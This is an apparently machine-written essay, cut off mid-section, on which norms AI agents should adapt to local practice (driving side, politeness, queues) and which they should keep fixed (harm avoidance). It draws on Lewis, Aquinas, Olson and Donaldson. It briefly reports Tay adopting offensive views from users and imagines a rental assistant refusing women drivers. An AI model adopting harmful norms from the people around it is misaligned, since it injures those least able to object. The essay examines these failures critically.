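# Which norms an AI agent should adapt to local practice and which it should keep everywhere

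## What it means for an agent to adapt a norm or keep it fixed

An AI agent is a program, or a machine controlled by a program, that chooses its own actions to complete a task. Developers often build an agent in one country and deploy it in others, where people have different expectations about which side of the road to drive on, how to queue, how bluntly to speak to an older relative, and how much risk a driver may impose on someone crossing the street. The developers then have to choose which of the agent's rules should change with the place and which should stay the same everywhere.

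Suppose a company trains a self-driving delivery vehicle in a country where traffic keeps right, then ships it to one where traffic keeps left. Almost everyone would agree that the vehicle should now keep left. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a driving program from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, on simulated Boston streets, and one of its cars stayed left and hit another head-on. Suppose also that most drivers in the new country roll through stop signs at walking pace instead of halting. It is harder to say whether the vehicle should copy them.

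### Norms, conventions and harm

A norm is a rule of behavior that members of a group expect one another to follow, usually with some sanction for breaking it. The sanction may be a fine, a honk or a cold stare. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the sanction part of the definition in *NormGym*, a test of how well AI agents pick up unfamiliar norms. In their definition, a norm publicly sorts behavior into the permissible and the impermissible, and is backed by other people's visible reactions rather than by a physical obstacle. The delivery vehicle can physically drive on the right in its new country, but other drivers will react.

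A coordination convention is a norm that people follow because others follow it, where a different norm would have worked as well. Drivers keep left because other drivers do, and keeping right would have worked too if everybody had done it. The reason for a harm-related norm is to prevent injury, suffering or the violation of someone's rights. Drivers brake for a child in the road because the car would injure the child, and that reason does not depend on how many other drivers brake.

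An agent adapts a norm when it follows whatever version people follow where it is deployed. It keeps a norm fixed when it follows the same rule everywhere, whatever local people do or permit. A fixed rule can still produce different behavior in different places. For example, a vehicle with the single rule "never drive toward oncoming traffic" will keep right in Boston and left in Singapore. Similarly, one of the 18 automated-vehicle experts interviewed for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) said that Dutch and American cyclists may share a commitment to avoiding harm and still behave differently at pedestrian crossings.

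Traffic codes do not sort their rules this way. For *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models handle different countries' road rules, researchers compiled a 20-section handbook for each country. It follows the order of that country's own code and includes driving side, pedestrian priority, driver-behavior norms, license plates and tolls. Some entries would be hard to classify anyway. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) notes that drivers may turn right on a red light in San Francisco but not in New York City. A rule like that settles who waits for whom, and it also affects how often turning cars encounter pedestrians.

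### What people do, what they approve of and what is right

The word "norm" has two meanings, and the difference matters at the stop sign. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) note that it can mean a rule or expectation that members of a group share, or the group's average behavior as an observer would measure it. They similarly sort the wording of norms into statements of practice and instructions, and find that one sentence can be both. Their Chilean example, that guests may come a little late to social gatherings but should be on time for business meetings, is both a description of what Chileans do and an instruction to visitors.

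An observer can count how many local drivers roll through stop signs, but the count doesn't show whether those drivers approve of it. If they honk at anyone who stops in front of them, rolling through is a norm in the full sense. But if they roll through themselves while telling their teenage children to stop and cursing drivers who roll past a school gate, the local norm is still to stop, even though most people break it. A self-driving car that copied the majority would then be breaking the norm too.

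On the ordinary view, whether rolling through is right is another question. Most people would want to know who gets hurt, and how often, before answering it.

### How an agent learns norms from behavior

Developers can write down some local rules. In Wang and colleagues' method, the map of the new city includes the direction of traffic, and the driving program practices on that map against copies of itself. Wang and colleagues concede that local driving culture and social conventions are hard to capture from a map. For those, developers can use learned constraints, which are limits on an agent's behavior that a program infers from what people do or approve.

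One source is demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the task. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, gathered such experience in London by having people drive its cars by hand for two months. Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* reports that this was meant to teach the technology local details such as zebra crossings, where drivers and pedestrians often use eye contact to settle who goes first. Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London* reports that autonomous tests followed.

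The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy the action people took in each situation. A more ambitious method tries to infer the limits people were observing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains this method with a small grid in which the agent looks for the shortest path to a goal. The program first plans a route with no limits and gets a straight line, but the human demonstrator took a detour. The program then treats the squares on its route that the human never entered as off limits, plans a new route around them, and repeats the comparison until its route matches the human's.

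In the delivery vehicle's case, using the right-hand lane to pass a line of waiting cars would save time, but local drivers hardly ever do it, so the program infers that the lane is off limits. Rolling through a stop sign also saves time, and local drivers do it constantly, so there is no avoidance for a constraint to explain and the program infers none. Both results fit the demonstrations, but the method assumes that the demonstrators already respect the right constraints, and at the stop sign that assumption is in doubt.

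Inferring norms from behavior is also difficult because many combinations of goals and limits can explain the same behavior. Researchers usually get around this by assuming they know the goal. A learner can also infer norms that don't exist. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a simulated learner that watched three experienced agents found more of their norms the longer it watched, but it also inferred many norms they did not hold.

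Some developers treat a community's safety habits as a local feature to reproduce. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) define driving culture as an informal collective pattern among local drivers that can conflict with traffic regulations. They trained a model on German highway data and recalibrated it with 1.33% of their Chinese data. The features they wanted to match included compliance with regulations and time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their speed. Recalibration cut the typical error on time to collision in China from 5.5 seconds to 1.8. A vehicle that kept a wider safety margin than local drivers would have scored worse on that measure. The researchers aimed for compatibility with local traffic and do not claim that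 local margins are the right ones.

Human feedback is the other main source. An annotator watches two recorded drives and picks the better one, or labels a single drive safe or unsafe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set out the usual way of turning such answers into a constraint. A program gives each drive a total cost C and assumes that

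P(annotator prefers drive A to drive B) = σ(C(B) − C(A)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal costs give 50%. If B costs two units more than A, the annotator should pick A about 88% of the time. The program adjusts the costs until these predictions fit the answers, and the vehicle must then keep its expected cost below a threshold. Li, Ruan and Geng object that the formula can rank drives correctly and still underestimate their expected cost, because real safety costs include rare and very bad outcomes. Rolling stops may well fit that description, since an annotator could watch hundreds of them and see nobody hurt.

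Feedback is closer than demonstrations to what people approve of, because a driver who rolls through stop signs every day can still label a clip of it unsafe. But a label doesn't include the reason for it. If an annotator prefers a drive on the left to one on the right, and a rolling stop to a full halt, the two comparisons have exactly the same form. She may have disliked the full halt because the braking was jerky. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) makes the general point that preferences reflect an unknown mixture of objectives. A log of local traffic has the same problem, since it records the positions and speeds of vehicles driving on the left and creeping past stop signs, but not the reasons for either.

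An agent might instead watch how people react when someone breaks a norm. In NormGym, Li and colleagues place a newcomer in a simulated café or shop whose other occupants follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. A red X marks anyone who breaks it. The newcomer's reward at each step is

R = R_task − λω,

where R_task is what it earns for progress on its own task, ω is 1 if it broke the rule and 0 if it did not, and λ is the penalty. The best language model they tested finished its task without a single breach in 55.3% of the test episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after their own sanctions, but learned little from watching others follow the rule or get punished.

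Even better learners would have trouble using sanctions as evidence of what a rule is for. The penalty λ does not depend on a rule's purpose, and the same may be true of punishment in human communities. Li and colleagues state, without testing it, that people punish breaches of arbitrary rules as seriously as breaches of rules that prevent real harm. If they are right, a vehicle cannot tell from loud honking whether it has endangered someone or only surprised them. Some driving data do not record honking at all. The realism score that Wang and colleagues use compares how vehicles move and does not directly assess horn use or courtesy gestures.

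### The same question for language models

People ask language models for advice, have them draft messages, and increasingly let them book, buy and negotiate on their behalf, all of which involves local norms. An anthropologist writing in The Jakarta Post describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. In faultless Indonesian, it recommended that he put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. The friend felt something was off. The anthropologist traces the advice to American assumptions about individual autonomy, whereas Indonesian social life gives more weight to consensus and harmony. This is one anecdote in an opinion piece, though the writer also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions in English and Indonesian and reports the same tendency.

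Two sets of norms apply when a model gives advice. Cheng and colleagues separate norms between people, such as how to address the eldest member of a household, from norms for the AI's own conduct toward its user, such as how deferential it should be. They tested Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on norms from many countries and found violation rates between 4% and 23%. Rates were lower for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. These figures are rough because the models are now old and other language models did the judging.

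How plainly to speak to an uncle seems to be a matter of convention, so advice about it could change with the country. But if the family is quarrelling about a relative who hits his children, an adviser that had learned to put family harmony first might recommend silence, and the children would suffer as a result.

### The two-part rule and four doubts about it

A simple rule seems to handle both cases: an agent should adapt conventions to local practice and keep harm-related norms the same everywhere. The vehicle drives on the left where others do, and it avoids endangering people wherever it drives. The language model suggests a tactful approach to the uncle where tact is the custom, but it doesn't advise a user in any country to keep quiet about violence to a child.

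Some practitioners already talk in roughly these terms. Among the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed, one wanted automated vehicles to adapt to local customs about who yields. Another wanted them to obey traffic law even where human drivers routinely ignore it, as at roundabouts. Each view comes from a single interviewee, so the two are illustrations, not a measure of expert opinion. The second expert also thought that a vehicle should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even if that meant breaking the posted limit, when strict obedience would raise the risk. This expert apparently held safety fixed and treated the law as a usual means to it.

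One of four doubts about the two-part rule comes from moral relativism, the family of views on which moral judgments are true, or norms binding, only relative to a group or framework. If one of these views is correct, a company that keeps a harm-related norm fixed in every country may only be applying its own country's standards elsewhere, and it would need another reason not to have its agent learn all its norms locally.

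Someone who rejects relativism can still doubt that harm separates the norms an agent should keep everywhere from those it should adapt. People disagree about what counts as harm, and a community may hold its rules about burial or respect for elders as firmly as its rules against injury. Breaking a pure convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, can also injure people.

Some practices belong to both categories. If local drivers expect one another to roll through stop signs, a vehicle that stops may get hit from behind, and a vehicle that rolls through may hit a pedestrian. This is a harmful convention, meaning a practice that people keep up because others do and that injures someone. One half of the rule requires the agent to follow such a practice, and the other half forbids it.

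Somebody also has to decide which norms the vehicle adapts and which it keeps fixed. That could be the company that built the vehicle, the government of the country that receives it, or the local drivers, through the behavior that the vehicle learns from. The pedestrians at the crossing, who bear much of the risk, may have no say in any of these cases.

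## Why an agent should follow local coordination conventions

The case for matching local practice is strongest for coordination conventions. Driving on the right is no better than driving on the left, so the makers of a delivery vehicle that kept right where everyone else keeps left could not claim to be following a better rule.

### Lewis's account of convention

The philosopher David Lewis explained rules of this kind in *Convention* (1969) using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He starts with coordination problems, in which people can match their actions in more than one way and all gain if they do. One of his examples is choosing a lane on a winding two-lane road.

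Suppose the delivery vehicle and another car approach each other on such a road. Each cell below lists the delivery vehicle's payoff first and the other driver's second, where 1 means they pass safely and 0 means they collide.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Vehicle keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two of the four outcomes, both drivers keeping left and both keeping right, are equilibria, which means that neither driver can do better by switching sides alone. A driver who does so goes from a payoff of 1 to 0. Both drivers therefore have a reason to match, but the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one side over the other.

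Drivers' expectations of each other settle which side of the road they use, without any need for an agreement. Drivers who have always seen others keep left expect the next driver to keep left, and that driver expects the same of them. So they all keep left, which gives them one more reason to expect it next time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces Lewis's full definition. A regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention when:

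1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would likewise have preferred general conformity to some other, incompatible regularity, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.

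All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

The phrase "all but one" fits a newly arrived vehicle, because all the other drivers already keep left and would prefer it to do the same. Its owner therefore has a reason to adapt it, and so does anyone who cares about the other drivers. Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms because people see that others expect and want them to conform, and they reproach anyone who doesn't. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that people could keep up a convention without treating it as a norm or punishing a breach. On either view, the vehicle should keep left, because a collision does the same damage whether or not anyone assigns blame.

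### How the share of followers changes the cost

Real traffic is never perfectly uniform, so it helps to ask how many people must follow a convention before an agent should. Let p be the share of oncoming traffic that keeps left, and let c be the cost of meeting a car head-on. For each oncoming car,

expected cost of keeping right = p × c

expected cost of keeping left = (1 − p) × c.

Keeping left has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than 1/2, and the two sides are equally bad at exactly 1/2. At p = 0.99, the expected loss is 0.99c on the right and 0.01c on the left, a 99-fold difference. On a trip past 200 oncoming cars, a vehicle keeping right would meet about 198 of them in its path, compared with about two if it kept left.

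Nothing in the calculation favors the left as such. If p is 0.01, the same reasoning puts the vehicle on the right.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on September 3, 1967. The neighboring countries already drove on the right, and more than 90% of Swedish drivers had the steering wheel on the left of the car, which gave them a poor view when they overtook in left-hand traffic. Despite this, 83% of voters chose to stay on the left in a 1955 referendum. Parliament approved the change eight years later anyway. Once it took effect, even people who had voted to stay on the left had a strong reason to keep right, because other drivers were doing so.

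The switch had to happen all at once. If drivers had changed sides whenever it suited them, two randomly chosen drivers would have conflicted with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of drivers keeping to one side. That is about 2% when p is 99% and 50% when drivers split evenly. The authorities therefore banned non-essential traffic in the early hours of that Sunday. Any vehicle still on the road had to stop at 4:50 a.m., cross carefully to the right, stop again, and wait until 5:00. On the following Monday the country recorded 125 traffic accidents, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays, probably because people were driving with unusual care. By 1969 accident rates had returned to their old level. Judging by accident rates, either side served Sweden about equally well once everyone used it. Okinawa switched from right to left in 1978.

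Sweden's switch also shows a danger of learning conventions only from past behavior. A driving program trained on Swedish traffic up to August 1967 would have had overwhelming evidence for keeping left, but it would have been on the wrong side of the road from five o'clock on the morning of the switch.

### Conventions that carry meaning

Conventions also let people communicate, and opposite gestures can express the same courtesy in different places. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that a Spanish host walks out of his house before his guest, to show that the guest is master of everything in it. In other countries, the host walks out last as a mark of deference.

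The guest is pleased only if he knows what the gesture means. In *Appearing Respectful* (1999), the philosopher Sarah Buss points out that a Spaniard visiting one of those other countries might feel slighted by a host who was doing his best to be polite. Buss thinks a group can attach almost any meaning to almost any act, and that this explains why manners vary between groups much more than other moral rules do. The driving table can be relabeled to represent this problem. One person chooses how to show respect, the other chooses how to interpret the act, and the respect gets across only when the two choices match.

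There may be no neutral form of politeness that a developer could choose for every country. Buss notes that very few actions count as greeting someone politely, whereas a great many count as refraining from killing her, and almost every encounter calls for a polite greeting. A language model writing to a customer in German usually has to call her either *du*, the familiar word for "you", or *Sie*, the formal one. If its developers fix either choice for all customers, some will find the letter rude or oddly stiff. Similarly, a guest whose travel assistant never mentioned that visitors take off their shoes may offend her host by keeping them on, even if the soles are clean.

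Queues settle who goes next, and waiting in one also shows other people that their time matters. *Why Manners Matter (1997)*, a philosophy dissertation, counts waiting one's turn in line among the practices of politeness that people have moral reasons to follow. But queues take different forms. Patients at one clinic might stand in a line, while at another each newcomer asks who arrived last and then sits down. A robot collecting a prescription at the second clinic would jump the queue if it rolled past the seated patients to an empty counter, even if it followed a rule against pushing ahead of anyone standing in line.

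Philosophers disagree about how much this matters morally. Buss holds that treating people politely is part of treating them with respect, so rudeness is a moral failing. Others place etiquette outside morality, and Buss doubts that either side could prove its position. The case for adapting requires only that people mind being insulted and that the local form is usually no harder to use than a foreign one. Buss was also writing about persons, and her view may not extend to a program, which may have no regard for others to express. But people will still read something into the program's greetings, and the company that chose those greetings could have chosen others.

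### What the IEEE recommends

*Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations from an initiative of the international engineering association IEEE, also starts its advice on norms with the community where a system will work. Developers should use empirical research to identify that community's norms, especially those that bear on the system's task, then build them in and check the result. The contributors consider a single set of norms for every system in every context unrealistic. They also advise against tailoring a system completely to each user's preferences.

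The community may be much smaller than a country. IEEE's examples include a nursing home and an apartment complex, and even there the norms will vary. Developers are supposed to make sure the norms they find represent vulnerable and underrepresented people as well as the dominant group. They should also expect norms to differ between machines, since the rules that matter for a self-driving car have little to do with those for a hospital robot.

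IEEE says that universal human rights must constrain which norms developers put into a system, although those rights are too general to determine how a robot should behave in a particular place. Its contributors expect local norms to prevail often when they conflict with the designers' own principles. In some cases, however, they think a community may have to be persuaded to accept a system that puts international law or humanitarian principles above racist or sexist local practices. They leave open which democratic procedure would settle such a conflict.

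Volunteers wrote these IEEE recommendations, which do not necessarily reflect the association's official position. They advise developers to start from a community's legal, social and moral norms, but Lewis's argument from coordination, by itself, gives an agent a reason to match only some of those norms.

### When the local convention is unclear

The calculation with p assumes that a local convention exists. In a city where people split about evenly between standing on the left and right of escalators, a robot gains almost nothing by copying the slight majority. It does better to look for a signal that everyone can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the value of such a signal with two friends who prefer different restaurants but would rather eat together than apart. Each gets 2 for a shared meal at her own favorite, 1 for one at the other's and 0 for eating alone. Each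 can expect 3/2 if they both follow the same coin toss, but only 2/3 if they randomize separately in the proportions that leave neither with a reason to change. Drivers use traffic lights in much the same way. Where there is no shared signal, an agent can still indicate early what it is about to do, or ask.

Conventions also change, usually with less notice than Swedish drivers had before they switched sides of the road. IEEE therefore recommends that systems, or their designers, keep comparing people's behavior with the norms already built in, and ask the community for guidance when they are too unsure. It also recommends that designers consult people before a system adopts a new norm, because learning without review can go badly. Such consultation would slow an agent's adaptation. The delay seems acceptable for forms of address but could be dangerous on a road where everyone else has already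 switched.

A widely used agent may also change the convention it tries to follow. If one language model drafts a large share of a country's business letters and tends to use first names, it could change what addressing someone by first name means there. Matching the local form at least avoids making that change for people by accident.

When an agent deals with visitors, it may be unclear whose convention to follow. On the road, visitors have to adapt because everyone shares the same lanes. But a hotel's booking assistant may be writing to a foreign guest who would read the local form of address as an insult. Buss advises people in this position to consider how the other person will interpret the act, and to drop their own code of manners if she is likely to mistake courtesy for rudeness. Here p is the chance that this guest will read the form as respectful, and the share of local people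 who would do so is only weak evidence about her. Guessing from her passport might offend her too, so it is often safer to ask how she would like to be addressed.

A visitor may also forget and drive on the wrong side. An agent should not stay in its lane in front of an oncoming car just because the convention entitles it to. To know when to give way, it needs to understand the general principle behind the local rule.

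When written rules differ from what people do, practice matters more for an agent trying to avoid collisions. If the sign at a one-lane bridge gives priority to uphill traffic but local drivers always let downhill traffic through, an uphill vehicle that relies on the sign will meet a car halfway across. The law still matters, partly because the vehicle's owner may be fined and partly because strangers can use a published rule to know what to expect of one another.

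What people actually do is a less reliable guide to manners. Gilbert imagines a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few people still send them. On Lewis's definition there is no such convention, since hardly anyone conforms. Gilbert and others find this implausible, and an assistant helping a guest after a dinner party has a practical reason to agree, because the hosts may still be pleased by a note and notice when none comes.

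### Which norms the argument covers

Not every local norm gives an agent this kind of reason to follow it. The philosopher Wayne Davis points out that fashions in dress do not solve coordination problems, because people don't usually care what others wear. A robot that ignored the local fashion might look odd, but it would not cause a coordination failure such as a collision.

The argument also depends on there being another rule that would have done the job. The philosopher Tyler Burge's test is whether the same people could have learned, with about as much effort, an incompatible convention that served roughly the same purpose. He denied that they must know about the alternative. In his example, an isolated society believes on religious grounds that its language is the only possible one, but the language is still conventional. Developers therefore cannot sort norms simply by asking local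 people which of their rules are arbitrary.

Alternatives are often only nearly as good. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees and that almost everything is at least a little conventional. The driving example can be extended to allow for this. Suppose that keeping right has some advantage of its own, worth b for each oncoming car, such as the better view that most Swedish drivers would have had. Keeping left is now cheaper only if

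p > 1/2 + b/(2c).

If b is a tenth of c, the threshold moves from 50% to 55%, and a vehicle surrounded by drivers who keep left should still do the same. But it gives something up by doing so, and somebody has to judge that the loss is worth it. If b is as large as c, the threshold reaches 100%, and keeping left is never the better choice, even if every local driver does it. An agent can adapt without losing anything only when b is zero, meaning that the alternatives would serve equally well.

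These payoffs also include only the drivers. If a local habit suits every driver but injures pedestrians, the pedestrians do not prefer that everyone conform, so the habit fails Lewis's fourth condition when the population includes them.

For some norms, such as braking for a child in the road, p makes no difference at all.

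## Why harm-related norms should stay the same everywhere

A vehicle that fails to brake for a child injures her just as badly in a city where nobody else brakes. Universalists, who hold that some moral rules apply to everyone whatever their culture, start from this fact, and most would apply the same reasoning to harm-related norms in general.

### The person who gets hurt

A broken leg is as painful in Jakarta as in Boston. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that distance alone does not reduce what people owe to someone who is suffering, and universalists think the same of borders and customs. Developers should not accept an injury in one country that they would design against in another just because of where the victim lives. Local conditions may call for extra care. A pedestrian who breaks her leg two hours from a hospital is worse off than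 one who breaks it near a hospital, so a self-driving vehicle should leave her more room, even if local drivers leave her less.

Harm-related norms should stay the same even where most local people approve of breaking them. Suppose 90% of a town's residents approve of rolling through stop signs, but most of the people hit by cars are in the other 10%, because they are too young, too old or too poor to drive. The 90% can say that the practice suits them, but no majority, however large, can consent to an injury on someone else's behalf.

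The victim's own consent does matter, since a fixed norm against injury that ignored it would rule out surgery and boxing. Universalists can therefore fix a norm like "do not injure people without their consent", but hard cases remain. In *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, Scherer (2015) mentions a case discussed by the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, in which workers at a global chemical firm's Korean plant refuse to wear helmets because of local custom. These workers are mainly risking their own heads, so their approval should count for more than the drivers' does. But it would count for less if the others ridiculed any worker who wore a helmet.

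Universalists also worry that an agent that learns local norms will learn them disproportionately from powerful people, who usually have more influence over the behavior and opinions it observes. Saudi Arabia did not allow women to drive until June 2018. A car-rental assistant that had learned its norms there in 2017 would have turned women away. It might also have found few women objecting, since those who drove in protest risked arrest. A human clerk with doubts could sometimes have rented to them anyway, but every copy of the assistant would have refused. The assistant would later have started serving women only because the government had lifted the ban.

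### Olson's argument from luck

In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (2022), the computer scientist Taylor Olson raises a related objection to agents that learn all their norms from people. He argues that such an agent may end up with true moral beliefs, but only if the people who taught it happened to be right. He calls this epistemic luck, the philosophers' term for reaching a true belief by good fortune. If worse people had taught the agent, the same method would have led it to believe the opposite.

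Olson's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from the people it talked to. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a cancer, and Microsoft took it down the day it came out. Cleaning up the training data would help, but Olson expects there will always be bad data in the world. In an earlier paper, *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), he and Kenneth Forbus described a program that learned norms from plain-language instruction, and they acknowledged that readers might wonder what would keep it from learning racial stereotypes.

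Olson does not think conventions raise this problem. An agent that learns to wear a suit to meetings hasn't been lucky, because its belief had no deeper standard to match. But he notes that some conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, can become moral norms because people have moral reasons to coordinate.

Olson wants developers to give the agent a few moral first principles as constraints. The agent would then try to trace each moral norm it hears back to one of them. If a user tells it that people should hate some ethnic group, the agent can record this as evidence of what people in that population believe without adopting it as a view of what anyone should do. If it reads that hurting people is fine in coffee shops, it should not add an exception for coffee shops. Olson proposed a test in which developers train the agent on correct judgments and then on the same judgments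 reversed. The agent should reverse its views on conventions but keep its views on harm.

One objection is that the first principles are testimony too. The agent would accept them because its programmers said so, which seems no better than accepting a norm because Twitter users said so. Olson answers that the principles should be abstract enough to depend less on any one society's outlook, but he doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

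Olson's argument does show that how an agent with no fixed norms behaves depends on the surroundings it happens to have. Guard rails make its behavior depend partly on the developers instead, who may also be wrong. This still has a practical advantage, because developers can publish a short list of principles for other people to inspect and dispute, whereas Tay's users changed its output in less than a day.

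### How a fixed principle takes local content

A fixed norm still needs local detail, as general principles always have. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, believed in a natural law that was the same for everyone, so he had to explain why human laws differed so much. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he described two ways to derive a particular law from the general one.

Aquinas held that some laws are conclusions drawn from natural law. "Do not kill" follows from "do no harm to anyone", so a lawmaker has no real choice about it. He called other laws determinations, which settle details that natural law leaves open. For example, natural law requires a community to punish wrongdoers but doesn't set the penalty, much as a builder who has to build a house must still decide on its shape. Aquinas thought that conclusions keep some of the force of natural law, while determinations have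 only the force of human law.

Braking for a child follows directly from the principle "do not endanger others", so it is what is called a conclusion from that principle. Keeping left is a determination, because the principle leaves the choice of side open and human law settles it. But once everyone in a country drives on the left, a driver who keeps right breaks the principle as well as the law. An agent can therefore work out which side to drive on from the principle and the side local traffic uses.

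The same method works for matters of degree. Let q be the chance that a pedestrian steps out as a vehicle approaches a crossing, and let h(v) be the chance that the vehicle injures her if she does, given its speed v. The developers set one limit r on the risk per approach and use it in every country:

q × h(v) ≤ r.

Say r is one in ten million. In a city where pedestrians trust cars to stop, q might be one in ten, so h(v) can be at most one in a million. Where only one pedestrian in a thousand steps out, h(v) can be as high as one in ten thousand. The vehicle has to approach more slowly in the first city because it learns q from local people but keeps the same limit on risk, r. By contrast, Lu and colleagues recalibrated a driving model to match Chinese drivers' time to collision, so the model in effect took its safety margin from local practice as well.

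This formula leaves out the freedom pedestrians lose when they are afraid to cross. If they rarely step out because drivers have scared them off, q is low and the vehicle is allowed to drive fast. It would then stay within its limit even if an old man waited ten minutes to cross or gave up going to the shop. Developers would have to count that loss as a harm too, or have the vehicle stop for anyone waiting.

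The exact value of r may also be partly a determination. Communities trade safety against travel time when they set a speed limit, and two communities could reasonably choose different figures. A universalist can accept some of this variation if it stays within bounds and the people who bear the risk had a say in it.

### Where a fixed list could come from

Human rights are the most familiar source of such norms. Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) covers life, liberty and security of person, and Article 5 prohibits torture. The text is public, and most governments have since joined binding treaties that build on it. Those treaties mainly bind states, but under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. A developer would still have to select the relevant rights, because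 some, such as the right to periodic holidays with pay in Article 24, offer little guidance for a delivery vehicle.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer looked for overlap between moralities instead. In *Thick and Thin* (1994) he recalls watching television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what the signs meant, although he and the marchers might have disagreed about how to run a fair health service. Walzer calls the shared part thin morality and, in a passage that Scherer quotes, describes it as principles "reiterated in different times and places". He expected it to consist mostly of prohibitions on things like murder, torture and tyranny. Walzer thought that people begin with a full local morality and discover the overlap when they meet, so he did not regard thin morality as a foundation on which each culture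 builds.

Donaldson and Dunfee drew on Walzer in *Ties That Bind* (1999). They imagine people from every country agreeing on terms for doing business with one another. These people would want communities to be free to make many of their own rules, within a range that Donaldson and Dunfee call moral free space, but would also want that freedom limited by hypernorms, which are principles basic enough for judging the norms of every community.

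On this theory, a local norm binds people only if most members of the community follow it, members can speak against it and leave, and it conflicts with no hypernorm. Even if the rolling stop conflicts with no hypernorm, it may fail the second condition. Pedestrians belong to the community that uses the road, and many of them have little say in how people drive and no other way to get to work.

Donaldson and Dunfee offer eleven types of evidence for identifying hypernorms, including consistency with the major religions, support from the laws of many countries, and endorsement by global business organizations. Scherer finds the list ad hoc. He asks why it has eleven items and not ten or twelve, and what to do when religious teaching and industry standards conflict. He also suspects that many of these standards reflect power struggles.

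Scherer concludes that the method involves a great deal of personal judgment, and their own verdicts give him some support. They prefer international standards of nondiscrimination to the Saudi driving ban, but they decline to treat truth-telling as a hypernorm in the case of market researchers who hide which firm hired them, even though religions, philosophies and laws widely require honesty. The method would be especially awkward for AI developers because it counts industry standards as evidence, and AI companies write many of their industry's standards.

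### Donaldson's test and a gift that may be a bribe

Donaldson had already given managers a more practical test in *Values in Tension* (1996), a Harvard Business Review article. One of his cases shows why a company cannot simply apply its home rules abroad. A manager at an American company in China caught an employee stealing and followed company practice by handing him over to the provincial authorities, who executed him. The practice was presumably reasonable in a country where a thief could expect a fine or a short sentence, but a company that cared about proportionate punishment would have needed a different one in China.

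Donaldson sets three core values as a minimum: respect for human dignity, respect for basic rights, and good citizenship. When a foreign practice conflicts with norms at home, a manager works out why they differ.

1. If it comes from the host country's level of economic development, the manager considers whether people at home would accept the practice at a similar stage. Lower wages might pass.
2. If it comes from cultural tradition, the practice is permissible only if the answer to both of these questions is no: can the company do business successfully there without it, and does it violate a core value?

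A local distributor might ask an AI agent that sells hospital scanners abroad to approve a New Year present for the official who will soon choose between bids at a public hospital. The distributor says that suppliers always send presents at New Year. The present could be a box of fruit for her whole department, like those other suppliers send, or a watch worth three months of her salary, delivered by courier to her home the week before she decides.

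This is a difference of tradition, so the two questions apply. A supplier who sends no fruit may seem rude and lose business, and fruit for the department violates no core value, so the agent can approve it. The watch fails the second question, even if every rival sends one and the company would lose the contract without it. Doh (2003) defines government corruption as the abuse or misuse of public power for private benefit, and an official who picks a scanner because of a watch fits that definition. Patients may get a worse machine and taxpayers may pay more for it, and neither agreed to the exchange. In *When Ethics Travel* (1999), Donaldson and Dunfee also conclude that bribery generally violates hypernorms.

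The agent needs local knowledge to tell a gift from a bribe, including what the official earns, what other suppliers send, and whether people give such presents openly. Gifts often create a sense of obligation, and people value them partly for that, so the agent can't reject every gift that does. A gift becomes a problem when the obligation conflicts with a duty the recipient owes to someone else. The monetary value at which this happens varies, and Donaldson observes that many Western companies came to set different limits on gifts in Japan than elsewhere.

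His first question is too strict for an AI agent. Read literally, it rules out the fruit if the company could have sold its scanners without it, even though the fruit hurts nobody and pleases the department. Developers could drop that question and rely on the second, but the agent's decisions would then depend entirely on three core values that are rather vague.

### How much people already agree

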